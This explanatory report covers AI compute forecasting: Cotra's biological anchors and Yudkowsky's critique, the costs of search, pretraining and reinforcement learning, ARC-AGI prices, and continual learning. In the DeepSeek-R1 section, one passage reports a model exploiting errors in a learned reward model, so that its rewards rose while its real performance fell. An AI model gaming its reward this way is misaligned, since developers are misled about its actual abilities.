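
training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

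At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, 10¹³ examples take 10²⁹ FLOP if each lasts one second, and 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts 12 days, or about 10⁶ seconds. Cotra's medians don't match these round numbers exactly because they combine ranges of inputs.

The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second is enough for labelling a photograph. A change in how a model runs a company might take months to show its effects, and the model has to keep computing all that time.

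But a model can sometimes learn a long task from short examples. Karnofsky describes a model that learns to read an unfinished essay and write a good next sentence. It can then write a whole essay by repeating that short task, although nobody trained it on complete essays. If scientific research can be divided in the same way, the short horizon applies and the median is 10³² FLOP. If research needs examples that last months or years, the median is 100,000 times higher. Karnofsky reports that the expert reviewers found this the most contentious part of Cotra's analysis, and some of them thought it overestimated the computation AI would need.

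Language models have since provided some evidence for the answer that requires less compute. They learn largely by predicting the next token, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that they now do tasks that take people hours. Developers also train them on longer tasks, so next-token prediction doesn't account for all of this ability. Some abilities, such as judging which research project will produce useful results in five years, may still need long examples.

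### Evolution as a search

Evolution produced the human brain through variation and natural selection. Cotra estimated that this process took 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying three rough numbers. Animals have had neurons for some 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, and that the average animal's nervous system, like that of a tiny nematode worm, performed perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s.

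Evolution's search took so much computation because each life provides very little information about which genes helped. Changing a network's weights one at a time takes far more computation than backpropagation, but it at least isolates the effect of each change. Evolution changes many genes at once, and an animal with better genes may still drown before it has offspring.

The genome anchor's median compute estimate is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor's, which shows how much computation a better search could save. Both anchors assume a search for a description about as short as the genome, but the genome anchor assumes the search uses gradients. It still assumes years of experience for each example, since a genome's effects take a lifetime to appear.

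Critics have pointed out that the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems, not their environment. If we add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment, less than half of what the neurons need, each ten-by-ten-metre plot of the Earth's surface gets about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of the speed of a gaming graphics card, and might be enough for a simple simulated landscape. But it is only 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings, so simulating a realistic world for the worms would take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

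Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. Many people therefore treat it as an upper limit, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom showed in 2012 that it could be too low. Intelligent life may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and only planets where it did evolve have anyone to estimate how much computation it took. A second run with the same amount of computation might produce nothing more intelligent than a fish. However, octopuses and crows became good at solving problems independently of primates, so at least part of the process probably didn't depend on rare luck.

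The uniform cortex is relevant to how much compute an AI developer would need. If evolution mainly discovered a general learning rule, anyone who finds that rule can skip evolution's search and needs only enough compute for a lifetime of learning. If evolution also gave people many specific head starts, developers have to design these or replace them with more training. A common learning rule therefore makes the lowest of Cotra's compute anchors more plausible and the highest less so, provided that somebody finds the rule.

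### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks none of these anchors is much use for estimating what AI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, so the comparison is useless. He argues that brains and AI systems also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation only looks more useful because people know less about how either uses it.

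Yudkowsky thinks the compute required falls as researchers learn more. He recalls that around 2006 someone estimated evolution's total at about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky says he considered the number ridiculously high at the time. He hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would do so well, but he expected people to find a method that needed less compute than repeating evolution. He also expects them to find one that needs less than the method Cotra assumes, gradient descent on a brain-sized network.

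This is a strong objection to treating a biological total as a minimum. The 20-watt example also shows that such a total may not be enough, since today's AI systems need far more power than a brain. Engineers therefore can't use the brain's total to work out how much they will need with current knowledge.

Yudkowsky also doubts that progress can be reduced to a steady fall in the compute a task requires. Some discoveries make a task possible that no realistic amount of compute could have achieved before. Cotra assumed that better methods halve the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculates that, on this assumption, someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. But in 2006, researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks with several layers, and more compute alone would not have given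 them a modern language model.

### The anchors and actual training runs

By 2022, developers had passed the plain count of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. Training Google's language model PaLM that year took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. One of the highest public estimates for a model released by the end of 2025 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor and a 200,000th of her short-horizon anchor. If the plain count were enough for any simple learning rule, PaLM should have learned about as much as an adult. Either current methods learn less from their compute than the brain does, or they lack something else.

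The anchors also assume the methods of 2020, and those methods have improved quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's model and a later version of it predicted that better algorithms would make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year. The actual figure was about three. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, an easy target on which progress was comparatively slow.

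Over six years, dividing the short-horizon anchor of 10³² FLOP by 1.3 each year reduces it to 2 × 10³¹, while dividing it by three each year reduces it to about 1.4 × 10²⁹. The higher figure is about 40,000 times Grok 4's training compute, and the lower one is about 270 times. Both reductions assume that methods which reduced the compute needed to train language models would reduce the compute needed for whatever those models lack by the same factor.

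Cotra's original median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten reports that putting the measured rates into the later version of her model moves its date from 2043 to 2030. Yudkowsky thought 2050 was too late because he expected researchers to find an entirely new approach before then. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach had appeared as of 2026, and most of Cotra's error came from how much cheaper the existing one became.

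## What was added to classifiers after 2012, and what it cost

In 2012, the best neural networks labelled pictures. Researchers have since used the same principles to build systems that play Go better than any person, write essays and solve competition mathematics problems. Much of the difference comes from searching through possible moves, training on raw text, and practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Each addition supplied something that image classifiers lacked, so the computation it required is some guide to how much a further ingredient might need.

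### Looking ahead in Go

Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Its network resembles an image classifier. It takes in a board position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. Earlier versions had first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program looks ahead. Before each move, it runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation takes the move with the highest total of

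average result so far + network's probability for the move ÷ (1 + number of earlier tries).

This version leaves out a scaling factor. Suppose the search has tried one move nine times, with an average result of 0.2 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the network gave that move a probability of 0.6. Its total is 0.2 + 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.26. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 has a total of 0 + 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.30, so the search tries it next. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it has tried most often.

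The search also trains the network. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the proportions in which the search tried each move, and its forecast of the winner gets closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search better. After 36 hours of training, a smaller version had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. A second network of the same design, trained on expert games, predicted human moves better but lost to the one trained by self-play.

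Training with this method took a lot of computation. The full version played 29 million games in 40 days. If a game lasts about 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, the network evaluated around 9 × 10¹² positions. Learning used about 6 × 10⁹ positions, each of which took roughly as much computation as three evaluations. So playing the games took almost 500 times as much computation as correcting the weights.

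The search also increased the computation needed for each move. Five seconds of search per move raised AlphaGo Zero's rating 2,130 points above that of its network alone. Taken literally, this gap means that the network alone would win about five games in a million against the full program. The smaller version ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. At that rate, five seconds would allow some 10,000 to 20,000 evaluations, depending on how much the larger network slowed the search, compared with one for the network alone.

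AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network improved play by over 600 rating points, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more, partly because it saved computation.

AlphaGo Zero may not have used its training compute well. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) derives a relation between network size and training compute from two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the relation also holds for Go, a network up to 100 times larger would have played better with the same training compute. However, a smaller network takes less compute to run, which matters when a player has only seconds per move.

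### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones used the AlphaZero method, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move.

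For example, suppose a program trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP has to examine 225 positions to find a good enough move. With 10¹⁶ FLOP of training, it needs to examine only 15, and with 10¹⁷ only one. Further training can't reduce the search below that.

Jones had expected that improving play through training would take much more compute than improving it through search. He attributes the result to a difference in the tasks: a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A developer can therefore choose how to divide compute between the two. More training makes sense for a system that will answer billions of questions, and more search for one that will answer a few very hard ones.

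He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which could have meant that a network had discovered a key insight, but found none. Between random and perfect play, strength rose steadily by about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in training compute. He cautions that this may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. In both Hex and Go, a program can simulate the result of any move perfectly and with almost no computation, which isn't possible for most real decisions.

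### One objective instead of many

In 2012, a network needed a separate set of labelled examples for each task. Labelled photographs taught it to name objects, and paired sentences could teach it to translate. Training on raw text replaced many of these tasks with the single task of predicting the next token. To predict how "The French word for cheese is" continues, a network has to learn some translation. Working out who committed the crime helps it predict the last line of a detective story. This training uses the same learning rule and measure of error as image classifiers.

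Developers needed far more computation to make good use of the new objective. Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as much computation as training AlexNet. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months.

A common formula for a language model's training compute is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the usual factor of 3 for training raises these two operations to six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar figure of 2.9 × 10²⁴, based on a more detailed calculation.

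Such a model also takes more computation to use than an image classifier. At two operations per parameter, an answer of 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 50,000 times as much as AlexNet needed to label a picture.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. "Secret sauce" here means a company's private techniques, not the missing ingredient this report discusses. The paper compares 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge.

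Training compute accounts for an estimated 80–90% of the best models' performance, and it grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period. Methods shared across the field improved enough to replace a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold per year. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and even models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency.

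This is good evidence that language models improved mainly through scale in those years. It can't show how much the change of objective mattered, because all 809 models were language models. A billion times more compute would not have enabled AlexNet to translate if it had been trained only on photographs and their labels. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, so they would largely attribute improvements from the reinforcement learning described below to better methods.

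Scores that once required a very large model came to need much less training compute. Among the major developers, the smallest training run that reached a fixed low score on MMLU-Pro fell from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Including smaller developers raises the reduction to about 8,000-fold. But a small developer may have trained its model on the output of a larger model, and the formula doesn't count the compute that went into that larger model.

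### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A model trained only to predict text imitates how people write, and people usually leave out most of their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, can teach a model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI used this approach in its o1 model in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described a version of the method in detail.

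Training began with DeepSeek-V3's base model, before any training to make it a helpful chatbot. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against a set of tests. It gave a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, but didn't judge the reasoning. Each answer then received the score

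(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0, ignoring the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

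DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, with 32 questions each time, producing about 5.3 million answers. The training raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody told the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason at length, but it learned to write much longer answers, which use more inference compute. Words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

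R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with some example answers and further rounds of reinforcement learning. It scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the original DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per hour for each processor. At the same rent, the extra training for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, or about 5% as much. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone used 3.75% of the base model's pre-training compute, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calculates. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

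The $294,000 is very low for such a large improvement, partly because it leaves out most of the research. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model, using other processors that the total doesn't include. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published language model, warns that such totals often omit repeated runs and tests. To find a good step size for one stage, its developers tried four settings, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that search alone would cost about $74,000.

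The method also needed little compute because DeepSeek-V3's base model could already answer some questions correctly. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so each scores zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model was right often enough for training to improve it. An untrained network would practically never write a correct proof by chance, even in many attempts.

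### How far developers have scaled this stage

Later developers spent more on reinforcement learning. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, which ran for three weeks on 512 processors. In October 2026, the electronics company Xiaomi reported in *MiMo-V2.6* that it had spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for its smaller one, Flash.

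The last two columns of the table compare these amounts with pre-training. The figures for Xiaomi are rough estimates that assume it paid as much per operation as DeepSeek did.

| Model | Reinforcement learning stage | Pre-training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | $0.29 million | $5.3 million | 6% |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | $0.53 million | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (2026) | $0.9 million | $7 million (estimate) | 13% |
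| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | $2.6 million | $12 million (estimate) | 21% |

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning's share of total compute should keep growing. In its experiments, the best share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. Xiaomi's larger model has about a trillion parameters, so applying this trend to it is a long extrapolation. The table also covers only developers who publish their models, and companies that keep theirs private may spend very different amounts.

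Much of the compute is needed because the model learns so little from each answer. When a model learns to predict text, every token in the data provides a correction. In R1-Zero's training, the model generated thousands of tokens of reasoning and received a single judgment on the final answer. Xiaomi's models worked on longer tasks, such as writing software, and produced 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the larger model's budget, and learning from them took 43.5%.

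Xiaomi used the remaining 12.7% for AI graders that compared attempts with one another instead of only checking whether each passed its tests. The model could then learn to prefer the better of two working solutions, such as the shorter one. During this stage, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* finds that different versions of reinforcement learning level off at different scores, so extra compute can't always make up for a poor version.

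Rewards are also harder to define outside mathematics and programming. For general questions, DeepSeek trained a separate network to score how helpful an answer was. When DeepSeek trained the model on these scores for too long, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 training steps. So the published cost of learning to solve checkable problems may be a poor guide to the cost of learning skills such as choosing a research question.

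### The price of one puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are fairly easy for people but were very hard for early language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens and cost about $4.50 at the price ARC Prize now uses. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

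| System | Date | Score | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The November 2025 figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and ARC Prize has verified the 2026 result. At a score of about 75%, the price fell roughly 50-fold in 11 months. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than the most expensive version of o3 for almost one nine-thousandth of the price, but this comparison exaggerates the progress because o3's extra attempts took 172 times as much computation and added only 12 percentage points.

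Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI never released the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) reported a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later based its estimates on the prices of other OpenAI models. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis* still uses an older estimate of $200 per puzzle. The price fell 34-fold if it started at $17, or 400-fold if it started at $200.

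Developers also had time to prepare for this kind of puzzle. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later models may have trained on many similar ones. In early 2026, *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.96 per puzzle. Its predecessor had scored 31.1%. So the improvement wasn't limited to the old puzzles, although the new ones have the same format. Price per puzzle also doesn't measure how much experience a system needs, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as a separate kind of efficiency.

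ARC Prize concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything" and that more compute would not have given GPT-4 the same results. It speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches through moves. At least some of the progress may have a simpler explanation. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same network design as DeepSeek-V3 and writes a single chain of reasoning without a tree search. A new kind of training and longer answers were enough to raise the score on the mathematics competition from 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

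### Cheaper answers and larger bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to cost. They then adjusted for hardware, which gets about 30% cheaper each year. This left a roughly threefold improvement per year, close to what Mertens and colleagues found in training.

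Over the same period, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold. On the science test, about half of the apparent progress was associated with spending more per question. For mathematics and programming, the share was much smaller.

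The rising trend is less certain than the falling one because it depends on only five to seven record-setting models per test. But prices from early 2026 also suggest that the last few points are expensive. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that on an index combining ten tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 and cost $2,486 to run, while the freely available GLM-5 scored 50 and cost $547, less than a quarter as much.

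So whether an ability gets cheaper depends partly on whether its users want a fixed level of skill or the best available. Someone who needs an ordinary letter translated benefits from the falling prices. A company that uses AI to search for new drugs may always want the best model and pay more each year.

### Whether the pattern will hold for an ingredient nobody has found

The central ideas behind search, text prediction and reinforcement learning would fit on a page or two, but the working systems take far longer to describe, and the details matter. The more than 40-fold difference between models from the same company suggests that a good idea can perform badly until someone finds the right settings and data.

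It is harder to say whether these ideas were costly at first. R1's extra training cost 5% as much as its base model, but that base model had taken about seven million times as much compute to train as AlexNet. Nobody could have paid for that in 2012, so R1's method would have had no base model to build on. The cost of an ingredient depends on what developers already have when they find it. A new learning rule that works on existing language models might add little to their cost, while one that requires starting again from random weights could cost as much as all the training done so far.

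The compute required fell later, partly because copying an ability takes less compute than discovering it. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 example answers, most of them written by its own models. For a model with seven billion parameters, this takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/5,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The smaller model also needs its own pre-training first. Developers could probably copy the results of a new ingredient in a similar way, but only if those results appear in the text of a system's answers.

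Cheaper chips and competition between developers would also reduce the price of almost any new method, but the rate is hard to predict. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over three years, the first rate would make an ability about 30,000 times cheaper, and the second about five times cheaper.

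This record also leaves out ideas that needed more compute than anyone had. Researchers adopted search, text prediction and reinforcement learning because each gave useful results on the computers of its time. A method that needed a million times more compute to do anything impressive would have looked like a failure or never been tested. The ingredients found so far are therefore likely to need less compute than those that remain. But an ingredient that needs little compute can also go unnoticed for a long time if it is hard to think of, as the fast Fourier transform did.

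Developers pay for pre-training once and spread the cost over all their users. If the missing ingredient is a way for a system to keep learning from its own experience, each user's copy would need its own training for as long as it is in use, and the total cost would grow with the number of copies.

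## What current systems are still said to lack

Continual learning is the ability people most often say AI systems still lack. A system with this ability would learn from experience while in use and retain what it learned, without losing earlier skills. Developers freeze a language model's weights before they release it. If a user spends an afternoon explaining how her company works, the model can use the explanation only while it stays in the context window, the stretch of text the model reads at once. The next conversation starts from the same weights, plus any notes the surrounding software has saved. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

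Experts disagree about how hard this is to fix. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the news site Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a major bottleneck that would last for years, and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Lawfare reports that no AI company has released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest example it mentions is the coding company Cursor, which updates its narrow Tab model several times a day.

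Sean Goedecke points out that a developer can change the weights of a model in use simply by running new user input through the existing training procedure. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills.

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by weights of 1 and 0 and adds the results. In its first task, the inputs are 1 and 1, and it correctly outputs 1. In a second task, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is 0. Training on the second task alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second weight unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network now wrongly outputs 0 on the first task. Weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the second task's training examples favored weights that still solved the first.

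IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy for catastrophic forgetting. The first, replay, mixes old examples with new ones, which in the toy network leads to weights of 0 and 1. Replaying one old example for every new one doubles the compute needed for training. The second limits changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, and the third adds capacity for new skills. The brain seems to use two systems, a hippocampus that stores new memories quickly and a neocortex that changes slowly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning.

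### Learning to learn by imitation

In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate what people write. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that this imitation can't give the model people's ability to learn.

His example is a program that starts with random weights and learns to play the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds. Developers train a transformer on the whole process to predict each move, then freeze its weights and let it play. To imitate the learning and not just the playing, the transformer would have to do with fixed weights what the first program does by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program, as AIXI does, could do this because the learning algorithm is one of those programs, but no real computer could run such an imitator.

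Byrnes also imagines a language model whose training text contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, but whose context window holds several textbooks on it. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, and understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the network can take before it produces the next token. A human student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she read, and pages that had been gibberish would start to make sense.

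One commenter replies that the model can write things down. It could work out what a matrix is, describe it in words, and read those words in at the first layer when it produces the next token. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the explanations that help it most. Writing things down removes the limit on the number of steps, but each token carries little information from the last layer back to the first, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

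Byrnes argues that such notes are just more textbook material, and that a reader who can't follow the textbook won't follow the notes either, though nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. His argument is good for a whole new field but less convincing for work that needs only a few new ideas beyond what the model already knows. The commenter thinks automating AI research may be that kind of work.

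Byrnes's argument is about imitation with frozen weights, so even if he is right, it doesn't rule out adding continual learning to a language model. He leaves open whether a system could collect its experiences and repeatedly train on them, and says the learning would then come from the training code.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly direct test of how far notes can take a system with frozen weights. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, challenge AI agents to adapt to new interactive environments. Earlier ARC puzzles show worked examples, but in these games the system has to find out what its actions do by trying them. In March 2026, the best score was 0.50%.

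A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves, and controls how much of the past it can read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, compaction, shortened the record of a long game so that the model could keep playing. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

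In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. ARC Prize puts the cost of that run at $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) also reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own method of managing context.

The same model produced both scores, so better context management recovered 37.2 of the 37.3 points it had lost, without further training. Most of its failures with the standard harness therefore came from poor access to its own past, not from reasoning failures that only a better network could fix. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model needed a new learning rule.

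The 99.9% score is much weaker evidence about continual learning. What a player must learn about one game fits in a modest amount of text, unlike a new branch of mathematics. Astra's weights also did not change during the test. The test can no longer separate the best systems. *AI #197* calls OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways. A test of puzzle games might miss that difference even if there were room above 99.9%.

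### Why companies might leave continual learning out

Perhaps companies could build continual learning but don't find it worth the money. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* considers the argument that teaching a model a skill once, in training, is much more efficient than having it learn the skill again for every user.

There is some historical support for this. *Dynamic Evaluation* describes a method that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2010, in which a network keeps training on the text it is predicting. This improved predictions, and many later networks used the method, but it fell out of fashion because companies preferred models that were simple to deploy and could serve many users quickly. The page tentatively suggests that the benefit might equal that of a tenfold increase in scale.

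Having a model learn once from everything it reads and writes would take a manageable amount of extra compute. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model (inference), so this would triple the arithmetic of inference. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel puts inference at 30–50% of an AI company's compute. At 40%, tripling it would raise the company's total by 80%.

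Separate weights for each user are a bigger problem. A processor has to fetch a model's weights from memory to use them. If 100 users share the same weights, one fetch can serve all of them, but if each user has different weights, the processor needs 100 fetches for the same number of tokens. Each user's copy also has to be stored, and at one byte per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take 671 gigabytes.

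Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by storing only a small correction for each user. For a table of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers, LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a 10,000-by-16 table by a 16-by-10,000 table. Together, these two tables hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points to work from February 2026 by the company Sakana AI, in which one network generates such a correction for another almost instantly. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning, which, as he uses the term, must be able to keep building new concepts on top of earlier ones.

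Google researchers have tried building learning into the network itself. Their Titans design has a memory module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising. A later design, Hope, has parts that learn at different speeds, so that fast parts take in new information and slow parts retain lasting knowledge. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model forgot the first language when it started learning the second, while a version with three learning speeds retained nearly all of it.

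These experiments were small. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. That works out to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/4,000 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Hope would also be awkward to offer to many users, because almost all of its weights can change in each session.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a newer result, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without ordinary training and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The result is more limited than the headline suggests. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. As of late November 2026, the newspaper had found no independent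 replication.

Developers have reasons besides cost to freeze a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that safety testers examine a fixed model, and their results hold until its developer changes it. Businesses also want their systems to keep working from one day to the next.

The economic argument explains fairly well why nobody sells a chatbot that retrains itself for each customer. It doesn't explain why no company has one shared model that learns steadily from all its users, which wouldn't need separate copies. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also points out that companies work hard to train their models in specific office skills, such as making slides. That would be an odd use of money if they expected their models to learn well on the job soon.

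A simpler substitute for continual learning may be good enough for many customers. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and summaries will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, a large enough context window might hold all of that experience. Patel doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because the stored context keeps growing. He also thinks that compressing experience is part of how people find general patterns in it.

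### Learning from less

A system with continual learning could still have poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of data to learn something. Language models need far more than people do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, which is a guess for illustration, hears about 130 million by the age of 18. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, which is about 85,000 times as much. Patel describes an even larger gap, writing that models are a millionth as sample efficient as humans during training.

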